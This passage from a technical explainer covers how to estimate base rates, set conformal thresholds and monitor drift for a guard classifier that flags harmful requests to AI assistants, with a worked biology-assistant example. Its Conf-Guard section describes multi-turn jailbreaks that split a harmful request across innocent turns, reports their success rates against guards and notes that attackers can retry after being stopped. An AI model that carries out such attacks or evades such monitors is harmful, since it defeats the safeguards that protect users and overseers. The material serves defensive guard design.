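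Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to 1/σ², where σ gets smaller as C gets closer to having no inverse. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the share of the rarest class in the source, so 1/σ² is 400 if 5% of source items are harmful and 4 if half are. They therefore recommend a balanced source to anyone who can choose which examples to label and doesn't know what the new base rate will be.

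With little new traffic, the estimate can swing widely. A regularised variant pulls it towards no change. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, give the formula in terms of θ, the difference between each weight and 1:

choose θ to minimise ‖Cθ − (μ − C1)‖ + Δ × ‖θ‖, then set w = 1 + γθ

C1 is how often each verdict would occur if nothing had changed, and the operator chooses Δ and γ. With Δ = 0 and γ = 0.5, the estimate for the second chat product would be 3.5%, halfway between 5% and 2%. This is reasonable when the sample is small and the shift is modest, but it understates a large shift.

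### Correcting each score

Once the company has a base rate, whether from this formula or from a labelled sample, it can correct the scores by Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = original odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate of harmful requests falls from 5% to 2%, the odds of a request being harmful fall from 0.053 to 0.020, a ratio of 0.39. A score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, and multiplying by this ratio gives corrected odds of 0.58, or a score of about 0.37. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by w(y), the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, and rescales the results to sum to one.

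This correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.95, so it doesn't change the ranking of requests. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, the best threshold is 0.1 on the corrected scores, which is equivalent to about 0.22 on the original scores. The corrected scores are right only if the original scores were calibrated on the source data.

### Estimating the base rate from all the scores

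The flag rate treats a request that barely reaches the threshold the same as one that scores 0.99. Saerens and colleagues use every score instead, through an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way of fitting a model when part of the data, here the labels, is missing:

1. Start with the base rate of the source.
2. Correct every new request's score for the current estimate of the base rate.
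3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

To see it work, suppose the guard gives only two scores, 0.703 to flagged requests and 0.0053 to the rest, which are the true shares of harm in the first chat product. In the second product, the estimate starts at 5% and moves to 3.2%, 2.6%, 2.3% and 2.2%, settling at 2%. Each round raises the likelihood of the new scores, whose logarithm is, apart from a constant,

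Σ log(s × π / π₀ + (1 − s) × (1 − π) / (1 − π₀))

where s is a request's score, π the new base rate and π₀ the old one. Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, point out that this function is concave, so any maximum it reaches is the best one.

The algorithm treats the scores as accurate probabilities, so they must be calibrated in the source. If the guard were overconfident and gave flagged requests a score of 0.95 instead of 0.703, the estimate would settle at 3.9%, almost twice the true rate of 2%. The formula based on flags would still give 2%, because it uses measured error rates. Garg and colleagues show that the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate has two parts. One part shrinks with the square root of the number of new requests, while the other is proportional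 to the calibration error and doesn't shrink as requests are added.

When scores are calibrated, maximum likelihood is usually more accurate than the confusion-matrix methods, including the regularised one. In experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and small photographs, Garg and colleagues found that its mean squared error was two to ten times lower. They first recalibrated the classifiers with a method that, for two classes, is the same as Platt scaling. When they gave maximum likelihood only the verdicts, it did about as well as black box shift estimation. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, so a reasoning guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 would gain little from using maximum likelihood.

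Saerens and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for EM. They trained neural networks on balanced data and tested them at base rates from 10% to 90%. When the true rate was 10%, the EM estimate averaged 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, EM was closer on two and the confusion matrix on one. Correcting the scores with an estimated base rate still raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% with the true base rate. An operator who wants better decisions can tolerate some error in the base rate, but an error of several percentage points would make the estimate useless where only one request in 200 is harmful.

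### When the formula fails in the biology assistant

In the biology assistant, 0.5% of requests are harmful and the false-positive rate has risen to 9%, so the guard flags 9.405% of requests. A company that still uses the 2% from general chat would calculate

(9.405% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 8.4%

The formula attributes every extra flag to harmful requests, so its estimate is about 17 times the true rate. The scores were already far too high, and the correction raises them further by multiplying their odds by 1.75, which turns a score of 0.60 into 0.72.

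The estimate is also imprecise when harm is rare, even if label shift holds exactly. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the formula:

variance of base rate ≈ (V_flag + π² × V_detection + (1 − π)² × V_FP) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)²

where π is the base rate and each V is the variance of a measured rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.5% and the false-positive rate is still 2%. The three measurements then contribute the following standard errors:

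| Measured rate | Measured on | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 100,000 new requests | 0.06 |
| Detection rate | 300 harmful requests | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 harmless requests | 0.50 |

The error from the false-positive rate is as large as the base rate, and neither more traffic nor more harmful examples can reduce it. Dobi and colleagues therefore set the size of their validation samples by the number of harmless items they need. This is the opposite of using a balanced source, and it suits an operator who already knows that harm is rare.

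At a false-positive rate of 9%, the standard error grows to 1.1 percentage points. The pilot flagged 90 of 1,000 harmless requests, for which the formula happens to return 0.5%. If it had flagged 80 by chance, the formula would have returned 1.7%, and if it had flagged 100, −0.7%. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 120,000 labelled harmless biology requests. The company's 5,000 labels, chosen by score, already estimate the base rate to within about 0.06 points, so the formula can't replace a labelled sample here.

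### Choosing which relation to hold fixed

An operator who doubts that the label shift assumption holds could assume that a different relationship carries over from the old data. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) divide base rate estimation into two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers label a sample from one dataset and estimate how the classifier's scores relate to the labels. In the extrapolation phase, they apply the same classifier to a new, unlabeled dataset and assume that one part of that relationship still holds.

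Analysts can estimate the new base rate of harmful items in two ways. The first assumes that harmful and harmless items each keep their distribution of scores, which follows from label shift. Analysts then try many base rates and keep the one whose predicted mix of scores best matches the new data. The second assumes that the calibration curve is unchanged, so an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. Analysts then convert each new score to a probability and average the probabilities.

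Wu and Resnick simulated datasets of 20,000 items in which one of the two assumptions was true, with a classifier that separated the classes well or badly:

| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming fixed score distributions | Estimate assuming a fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
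| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the right assumption, the estimate was good even when the classifier was weak. The wrong assumption put the estimate off by a few points with the strong classifier and by 36 to 65 points with the weak one. An operator who isn't sure what has stayed the same is therefore safer with a better classifier.

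Assuming a fixed calibration curve dampens any change in the scores. In the second chat product, it would give an estimate of 3.2%, the same as the first step of the EM algorithm, when the true rate is 2%. It also limits the possible estimates. If the guard gives only the two scores above, the estimate can't fall below 0.53%, even if the guard flags nothing. Assuming fixed score distributions amplifies changes in the scores and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

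Both assumptions fail for the biology assistant. The true rate of harmful requests is 0.5%, but assuming a fixed calibration curve gives an estimate of 7.1%, and assuming label shift gives 8.4%. A company that tried both methods might mistake their rough agreement for confirmation.

Wu and Resnick also applied both approaches to comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for every week of 2022. Their classifier was Jigsaw's Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. They calibrated it on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. Overall, they estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. The choice of assumption changed the weekly estimates much more than sampling error did. Late in 2022, the estimates for Twitter/X were lower than those for Reddit under label shift,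 but higher under a fixed calibration curve.

In May 2022 the service began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick calibrated the new version on the same labelled comments. After the switch, their toxicity estimates changed only slightly if they assumed a fixed calibration curve, but dropped sharply if they assumed label shift. Toxicity is unlikely to have fallen on all three platforms that week, so they count this in favour of the fixed curve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that understates every change would also understate one caused by a new classifier. They also argue that readers judge a comment by its words, which fits covariate shift better than label shift, but covariate shift alone doesn't keep the curve fixed.

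Researchers call estimating the share of items in each class "quantification". Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, used it to study 16,828 Reddit users after the site banned many communities in 2020. They estimated what share of users became more or less active, became more or less toxic, or took part in a wider or narrower range of communities. Changes in activity and toxicity were easier to estimate than changes in range. They consider it naive to classify each item and count the results, which is equivalent to using the flag rate as the base rate.

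Tessa and colleagues also note that researchers have tested most quantification methods only under label shift. In their own test, for example, they chose 1,000 random sets of class shares and drew 500 users to match each set, so each class looked the same every time. Lipton, Saerens, Garg and their colleagues built their test sets in much the same way. The good results for these estimators therefore show that they work under label shift, but are very weak evidence of how well they would work for a guard model that moves to a new field.

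### Checking whether label shift holds

Saerens and colleagues test for a changed base rate by comparing the likelihood of the new data at the old and the estimated base rates. If nothing has changed, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for two classes. In their simulations, the test detected all 80 changed base rates and raised no false alarms in ten unchanged cases. They advise correcting scores only when the test finds a change, because an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy. However, the test doesn't check for label shift, so in the biology assistant it would find a highly significant change and treat it as a change in the base rate.

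Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check the label shift assumption. The operator applies the estimated weights to the old labelled examples, then measures the statistical distance between them and the new traffic on many features at once. If the assumption holds, the reweighted examples should match the traffic about as closely as sampling error allows.

A simpler version needs only the scores. Under label shift, the formula should give the same base rate at every threshold, apart from noise. At the original threshold, the biology company estimates a base rate of 8.4%. At the higher threshold from the earlier test, the guard flags 2.29% of biology requests. If that threshold catches 60% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones in general chat, the formula gives 3.2%. This mismatch tells the company that something other than the base rate has changed. Quantification researchers sometimes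 take the median of the estimates from many thresholds, a method called median sweep, but here that would hide the mismatch.

Checks on unlabelled traffic can't prove the assumption, because any such check would give the same result for the two imagined biology assistants, whose requests are identical. Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers and trusting the assumption under which their estimates agree. This helps if the classifiers make different mistakes, but two classifiers trained on general chat could easily agree on a wrong estimate because both score virology questions too high.

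Their other suggestion is more reliable. The operator labels a second sample, from the new traffic, and checks which relation held. Neither held for the biology company, because both the false-positive rate and the precision changed sharply. The company should treat its labelled biology requests as a new source and use the formula only for later changes within the assistant.

### Base rates that keep moving

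The share of harmful requests can change from week to week. Lipton and colleagues point out that an operator who re-estimates this share from recent traffic has to choose how far back to look. Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests a day, 0.5% of them harmful, and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 2%. Sampling error in the flag rate alone would give a one-day estimate a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for a ten-day estimate. But if the harmful share doubled to 1% yesterday, the ten-day estimate would have risen only to 0.55%.

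The formula estimates changes in the base rate more accurately than the base rate itself. If the company has measured the false-positive rate as 2.5% when it is really 2%, every day's estimate is too low by about the same amount, so the difference between two days' estimates is almost unaffected. This is true only while the real false-positive rate stays constant. If it rose from 2% to 2.5%, the estimated base rate would more than double, even though no more people were misusing the product.

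Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, study how to keep retraining a classifier in this situation. In each round their algorithm receives a few unlabelled items and estimates the class shares by black box shift estimation. It then combines them with losses measured on the old labelled data:

estimated loss = Σ (estimated share of class k) × (average loss on old examples of class k)

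The algorithm adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates of class shares to zero, but this algorithm keeps them because removing them would bias the average.

Bai and colleagues compare the algorithm with an ideal one that uses the best classifier for each round. The total extra loss over T rounds, called dynamic regret, grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of all the changes in the class shares. The average extra loss per round is at most proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), so the bound halves if the shares change an eighth as much per round. The best step size depends on how fast the shares change, which is unknown in advance, so the algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes and combines them. A second version reuses past rounds and has a better bound when the changes follow a pattern, such as a weekly cycle.

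An operator with a fixed guard model can skip the retraining and correct the scores again whenever the estimated base rate changes. The guarantee also requires that no new class appears and that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same in every round. Harmful requests are unlikely to meet that condition for long if their senders are trying to get past the guard.

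## Setting thresholds with conformal guarantees

The cost rule for choosing a threshold works only if scores are accurate probabilities, and every correction so far leaves some error in them. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the threshold from the ranks of labelled examples' scores. The resulting limit on the error rate holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, and for any number of examples. It requires the labelled examples and the new item to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but a set of general chat requests followed by one from a biology assistant does not.

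### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is called split conformal prediction, because it keeps the calibration examples separate from the training data:

1. Fix the classifier, and set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training it.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its true label fits the classifier's output. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.
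3. Choose an error rate α. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest nonconformity score.
4. For a new item, output every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. If k is larger than n, output all the labels.

With nine examples and α = 10%, k is 9, so q is the largest of the nine scores. The new item's true label has a nonconformity score too, which makes ten. If the ten are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new score exceeds q with a probability of one in ten. More generally, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, and the output contains the true label whenever that rank is k or lower. If k is at most n and there are no ties,

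coverage = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise the coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues, who give this proof, note that without ties the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it exceeds the target very little.

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier still reaches the target, but only by giving most items both labels, "harmless" and "harmful".

### Limiting the miss rate

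Overall coverage is a poor target when harm is rare, since a classifier can reach it by calling everything harmless. An operator who wants to limit misses can apply the same argument to harmful items alone. Suppose the biology company has 200 harmful requests and will accept a miss rate of 5%. It multiplies 0.05 by 201, rounds down to 10, and uses the 10th-lowest score as its threshold. The guard misses a new harmful request only if it is among the 10 lowest-scoring of all 201 requests, including the new one, so the probability of a miss is 10/201, or just under 5%.

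This probability is an average over all the sets of 200 requests that the company might have collected. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the true miss rate varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores are continuous, it follows a beta distribution with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For the company, the miss rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It would be between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 5% for 45% of them.

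*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the tail of this distribution to measure how often a calibration set is unlucky. An operator can use that frequency to choose a safer threshold. If the company took the 5th-lowest score instead of the 10th-lowest, the miss rate would average 2.5% and would exceed 5% for fewer than 3% of calibration sets. The guard would also flag more harmless requests.

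A 1% miss-rate target needs at least 99 harmful examples, because 0.01 × (n + 1) has to reach 1. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the target flags everything. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score among them, and the true miss rate still has a 14% chance of being above 2%.

### Limiting the false-positive rate

The same calculation on harmless items limits false positives. With the 1,000 harmless requests from its pilot and a 2% target, the company would flag only requests that score above the 20th-highest of them. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, express the rule as a p-value:

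p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Flagging an input whenever its p-value is at most α keeps the average false-positive rate at or below α. One calibration set can support several levels of response. In one email filter, a message is cleared if its p-value is above 0.10, blocked if it is 0.005 or less, and sent to an analyst or a specialist if it is in between. On average, at most 10% of legitimate messages should therefore be reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked.

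Bista and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and compared this rule with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data. Both aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Scorer | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Detection, ordinary | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
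| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The prompted models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so a threshold had to include or exclude large groups of tied emails. For GPT-4o, even the most lenient threshold that met the target lost more than a third of the detections. Sampling GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaging three runs gave a finer scale. Detection rose from 28.5% with one sampled run to 73.2% with three, and false positives stayed at about 0.5%.

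The table probably overstates the advantage of conformal calibration. The validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold with a 1% rate on those would almost never have a 4% rate on similar emails by chance. The ordinary method may have handled ties badly, in which case choosing the threshold more carefully would have removed much of the difference.

### What each set of labels means for action

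A company can use both limits at once. The output includes "harmful" unless the score is unusually low for a harmful request, and "harmless" unless the score is unusually high for a harmless one. Suppose the company allows 10% misses and 2% false positives. In the biology example, the two thresholds are the original one, which catches 90% of harmful requests, and the higher one, which flags 2% of harmless requests. Per 100,000 requests:

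| Output | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share harmful | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {harmless} | 50 | 90,545 | 0.06% | Let through |
| {harmless, harmful} | 150 | 6,965 | 2.1% | Send to a reviewer |
| {harmful} | 300 | 1,990 | 13% | Hold until a reviewer decides |

An output of {harmful} means only that few harmless requests score that high, and 87% of the requests in that row are still harmless. A company that refused them all would turn away between six and seven harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. To choose an action, it still needs the calibrated probability and a judgment of how bad each kind of error is.

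The middle row contains the requests the classifier can't sort at the chosen error rates. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, warn that an operator with only two labels may be disappointed by how often both appear, and suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful in that case. With a very accurate classifier, the thresholds can cross, and some scores then fit neither label. Requests with those scores look unlike both sets of examples and also deserve a human check.

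### Groups that the average hides

Both limits are averages over a whole class, so a small group can fare much worse. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 90% coverage because it has memorised 90% of the population, but fails on everyone who was not in its training data.

Suppose 190 of the biology assistant's 200 harmful examples are about chemicals and 10 are about viruses, and the virus examples have the 10 lowest scores. The company's threshold then flags every chemical example and misses nine of the ten virus examples. The overall miss rate is on target, but the guard offers almost no protection against what may be the most dangerous type of request.

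The company can calibrate each type separately, but it has to know the types in advance and have at least 19 examples of each for a 5% limit, or 99 for a 1% limit. Zhou and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible input without strong assumptions or sets of labels too large to be useful.

### Correcting for a known kind of shift

The separate limits for harmful and harmless items remain valid under label shift, unlike a guarantee on overall coverage. If harmful requests become rarer but look the same, a new harmful request is still exchangeable with the old harmful examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that these per-label guarantees stay exact without an estimate of the new base rate, though each label needs enough examples of its own.

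They also give a version for overall coverage, which weights each example by w(y), the ratio of its label's new base rate to its old one. The guarantee is exact if the operator knows these ratios, but holds only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated from unlabelled traffic. An operator who cares about the miss rate and false-positive rate rarely needs this version, unless there are too few examples to calibrate each label separately.

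Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, using the importance weights w(x) from the section on reweighting. Each calibration example counts for a share of the total instead of 1/(n + 1):

share of example i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new item, whose own share has w(x) on top. To limit misses, the company lets a request through only if its own share, plus the shares of all harmful examples that scored as low or lower, is at most α. Under covariate shift the weights for harmful items alone differ from w(x) only by a constant factor, which cancels.

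Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on aircraft-wing noise data with a 90% coverage target. A covariate shift reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. However, they had created the shift themselves and used the true weights. The company would have to estimate the weights for text, and in Leong's experiments such estimates often collapsed to a single value.

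Even correct weights can make the rule very strict. Suppose 20 of the 200 harmful examples are biology questions with a weight of 8, and the other 180 have a weight of 0.22. The weights add up to 200, so a new biology question has a share of 8/208, or 3.8%. With a 5% limit, the guard could let it through only if it scored below all 20 biology examples. With a 1% limit, the guard would have to flag every biology question, because the question's own share exceeds the limit.

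### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the assumption about what kind of shift has occurred. The operator gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data, and

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after example i and the new item swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the items are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new item. A sharper version compares only the nonconformity scores, so changes in the text that don't affect the scores don't add to the distance.

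Suppose the company has 200 harmful examples from last year, whose scores are at a distance of 0.10 from today's, and 50 recent ones at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is (200 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.02) / 251, or 16 percentage points. If each old example has a weight of 0.05, the bound falls to 5 points, so a threshold set for a 5% miss rate guarantees a rate of at most about 10%. The threshold then depends mostly on the 50 recent examples, which makes it less stable.

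Barber and colleagues suggest giving calibration examples steadily less weight as they age. On Australian electricity data, this kept coverage close to 90% during a long period when the ordinary method's coverage fell far below that. If nothing has changed, the guarantee still holds with these fixed weights. Tibshirani and colleagues' weights lack this protection because they are correct only for the shift they were designed for. An operator who receives a steady supply of labels can also adjust the threshold as the labels arrive, as part of monitoring.

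The bound describes how a guarantee weakens, but an operator can rarely calculate it. Bista and colleagues use a simpler form in which the false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the distance between the old and new harmless items. In the biology assistant, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 9%, so ε must be at least 0.07. The company knows this only because it labelled new requests, and it can use those labels to recalibrate instead.

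Tests for changes in the inputs are a poor substitute for labels. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one company's supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, which had a target of 90%, dropped by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the shift was almost unrelated to the drop in coverage. How heavily a model relied on one input feature did predict the drop. This worked for boosted decision trees but much less well for neural networks, so it is unlikely to help with a guard model.

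### Using a few new labels, or none

Zhou and colleagues split a small labelled sample of the new traffic in half. They train an "audit" model on one half to predict when the old classifier is right, then combine the two models' outputs and calibrate the result on the other half. Because the calibration examples come from the new traffic, the coverage guarantee holds whatever the shift was. A variant also guarantees coverage separately for items on which the audit model predicts the classifier will do badly.

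The biology company can't use its 5,000 labels for this as they are, because it chose them by score, so they aren't exchangeable with ordinary requests. It knows each request's chance of selection, so it can use weighted conformal prediction with exact weights. But its sample contains 120 harmful requests that the guard flagged, each representing 3.76 requests, and only one that the guard missed, representing 36.2. A new request below the old threshold would have a weight of 36.2 out of a total of 524, including its own weight, or 6.9%. That exceeds a 5% limit on misses, so the guard would have to flag everything. A different formula wouldn't fix this, because the company has too few examples of harm that the guard misses.

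In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) combine many old labels with a few new ones and set a separate threshold for each class. Their guarantee requires the density ratio between new and old inputs within each class. They let the chance that a given input is harmful change, as long as the ranking of inputs by that chance stays the same, which keeps the old scores useful. This assumption can fail if virology questions are more likely to be harmful than chemistry questions in general chat but less likely among biologists.

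An operator with no new labels can treat the classifier's own predictions as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a lower bound on this method's coverage, assuming that base rates stay fixed and that the inputs in each class move only a limited distance. The bound falls below the target by an amount that depends on the classifier's loss on the old data and the size of the shift. On heavily distorted photographs of ten kinds of object, the method achieved 29% coverage against a target of 80%, slightly worse than with the old labels. Replacing the least certain predictions with random labels raised coverage to 78%, but the prediction sets then contained almost five of the ten labels on average.

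The circularity is worse for a guard model than these averages suggest, because a harmful request that the guard confidently misses gets the label "harmless" and so never enters the calibration set for misses.

### Conf-Guard: stopping a conversation in time

The methods described so far assess one item at a time, but some attackers spread a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets a threshold for whole conversations, to end at least a chosen share γ of attacks before the user sees a harmful answer.

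After each turn, the system computes a score from the conversation so far. Unlike the scores used elsewhere, a low value here is suspicious. The system checks each answer before showing it and ends the conversation the first time the score is at or below a threshold λ:

last turn shown = (first turn with a score ≤ λ) − 1

If the score never falls that low, the conversation continues normally. A second version evaluates the user's message before the assistant answers, which saves computing power.

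To choose λ, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. Conf-Guard uses the lowest λ for which

share of these attacks stopped in time ≥ γ × (n + 1) / n

Zhang and colleagues prove that the system will then stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ, assuming that the n + 1 attacks are exchangeable and that the developer chose the score function without using them. They derive this from a more general result, conformal risk control, but the rank argument also works. Raising λ never makes the system end a conversation later, so each attack has a critical value, the smallest λ at which the system stops it in time. With 416 attacks and γ = 95%, the threshold is the 397th-smallest critical value. The new attack's critical value is equally likely to have any rank among the 417, so the system stops the attack in time with probability at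 least 397/417, or 95.2%.

#### The benchmark and false refusals

No existing dataset had the labels Zhang and colleagues needed, so they had one language model attack another, using 13 published strategies on 10 topics. This produced two collections, one in which Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in which GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. A third collection combined attack prompts written by human testers with ordinary conversations from WildChat. They also made a version of each collection in which they instructed the assistant to comply, so that its refusals wouldn't hide the guard's failures. Three people checked a tenth of the attacks in the compliant versions and agreed with 95.5% of the automatic labels on average.

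Tests on 78 combinations of dataset, setting and underlying classifier showed no violation of the guarantee beyond sampling error. The calibration and test attacks came from the same source, so these results confirm the theorem where its assumption holds.

The theorem sets no limit on false refusals, meaning harmless conversations that the system ends. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce them with a better score. They added a measure of how far a turn lies from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns to the output of an existing jailbreak classifier, and also tried stopping when either signal, or both, crossed its own threshold. For each dataset they then picked the best version on validation data. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded when the system ended 5% of harmless conversations:

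| Attacks | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini, compliant assistant | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT, compliant assistant | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Human-written | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Human-written, compliant assistant | 47.2% | 56.2% |

The gains over the best classifier are small on the machine-written attacks and larger on the human-written ones, but the human-written test sets contain fewer than 90 attacks each, so their rates are uncertain by about ten percentage points. The last row matters more to an operator because nearly half of the human-written attacks succeeded against the compliant assistant, so guaranteeing to stop 95% of them would require ending far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

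False refusals could be even worse in a specialised field. If the reference collection contains everyday conversations, a biologist's questions will lie far from all of them and look suspicious for that reason alone. The biology company would need to fill the collection with its own users' harmless questions.

Zhang and colleagues also recalibrated with as few as 15 attacks, and the guarantee still held. But with only 15, the guarantee is less useful for strict targets, because any γ above 15/16 (93.75%) forces the system to end every conversation at the start.

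#### Attacks missing from the calibration data

To break exchangeability, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 10 of the 13 strategies and tested on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the score relied on Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only prompts. The test was fairly mild because it used one dataset, and the same language model wrote both the familiar and the unfamiliar attacks on the same ten topics. They name newly invented jailbreaks as a main limitation.

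They argue that exchangeability is nevertheless a weaker assumption than it seems. Suppose a developer repeatedly picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool and asks for that person's best attack. The resulting conversations are exchangeable, even though each attacker adapts from one turn to the next, because the theorem doesn't require the turns within a conversation to be exchangeable. A developer could do this by hiring randomly selected teams of testers.

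The argument is correct, but it covers only the next attacker from the same pool. Hired testers' conversations are exchangeable with one another, but they are exchangeable with real attackers' conversations only if the testers use the same strategies in the same proportions, with similar skill and effort. This is a strong assumption for the biology company, because the few people who would seriously misuse a biology assistant may have little in common with professional testers.

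The attacks used for calibration also have to happen under the same conditions as those in deployment. In the benchmark, the attackers faced an assistant with no guard, so none learned what would end a conversation. In deployment, people find out when the system stops them, and they can start again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who attack the guarded system and may retry would give more realistic calibration data, but the developer would then have to treat each person's whole series of attempts as one example. Changing the threshold afterwards would also change what later attackers learn. Conformal methods built for attacks replace exchangeability with an assumed limit on how far an attacker can alter an input.

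## Monitoring live traffic and updating the threshold

The biology company has set its threshold using labelled requests from its own users, but those users will change. When a new university signs up, or an outbreak makes one virus a popular subject, the guard's error rates can change even if the threshold stays the same. The company has a score for every request immediately, whereas labels come days later, if at all. It can therefore detect a change quickly by monitoring scores, but it needs labels to measure errors and distinguish more misuse from more harmless questions that look dangerous.

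### The monitoring loop

A score monitor works in four steps:

1. Save a reference sample of scores from a period when the guard worked well.
2. Compare the latest requests, for example the last 100, with the reference, and express the difference as one number.
3. Raise an alarm if that number exceeds an alarm level that normal traffic rarely reaches.
4. After an alarm, label a sample of recent requests to find out what changed.

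The reference has to come from the biology assistant, because with general chat as the reference, the monitor would raise an alarm on the first day and never stop. Leong froze the reference so that slow changes could not become part of it. For long-running products, Leong recommends a rolling reference because normal traffic drifts too, though this can miss a change that happens slowly enough.

The monitor can also compare embeddings, which may reveal a new subject even if the scores look the same. One statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity between recent and reference embeddings with the similarity within each group. In Leong's tests it raised an alarm on all 120 shifted streams at the first full window of new items. It also raised false alarms on 0 to 10% of unchanged windows, depending on the classifier.

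### Kolmogorov–Smirnov windows and CUSUM

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s|

If 91% of the reference scores are below 0.6 but only 70% of the last 100 scores are, D is at least 0.21.

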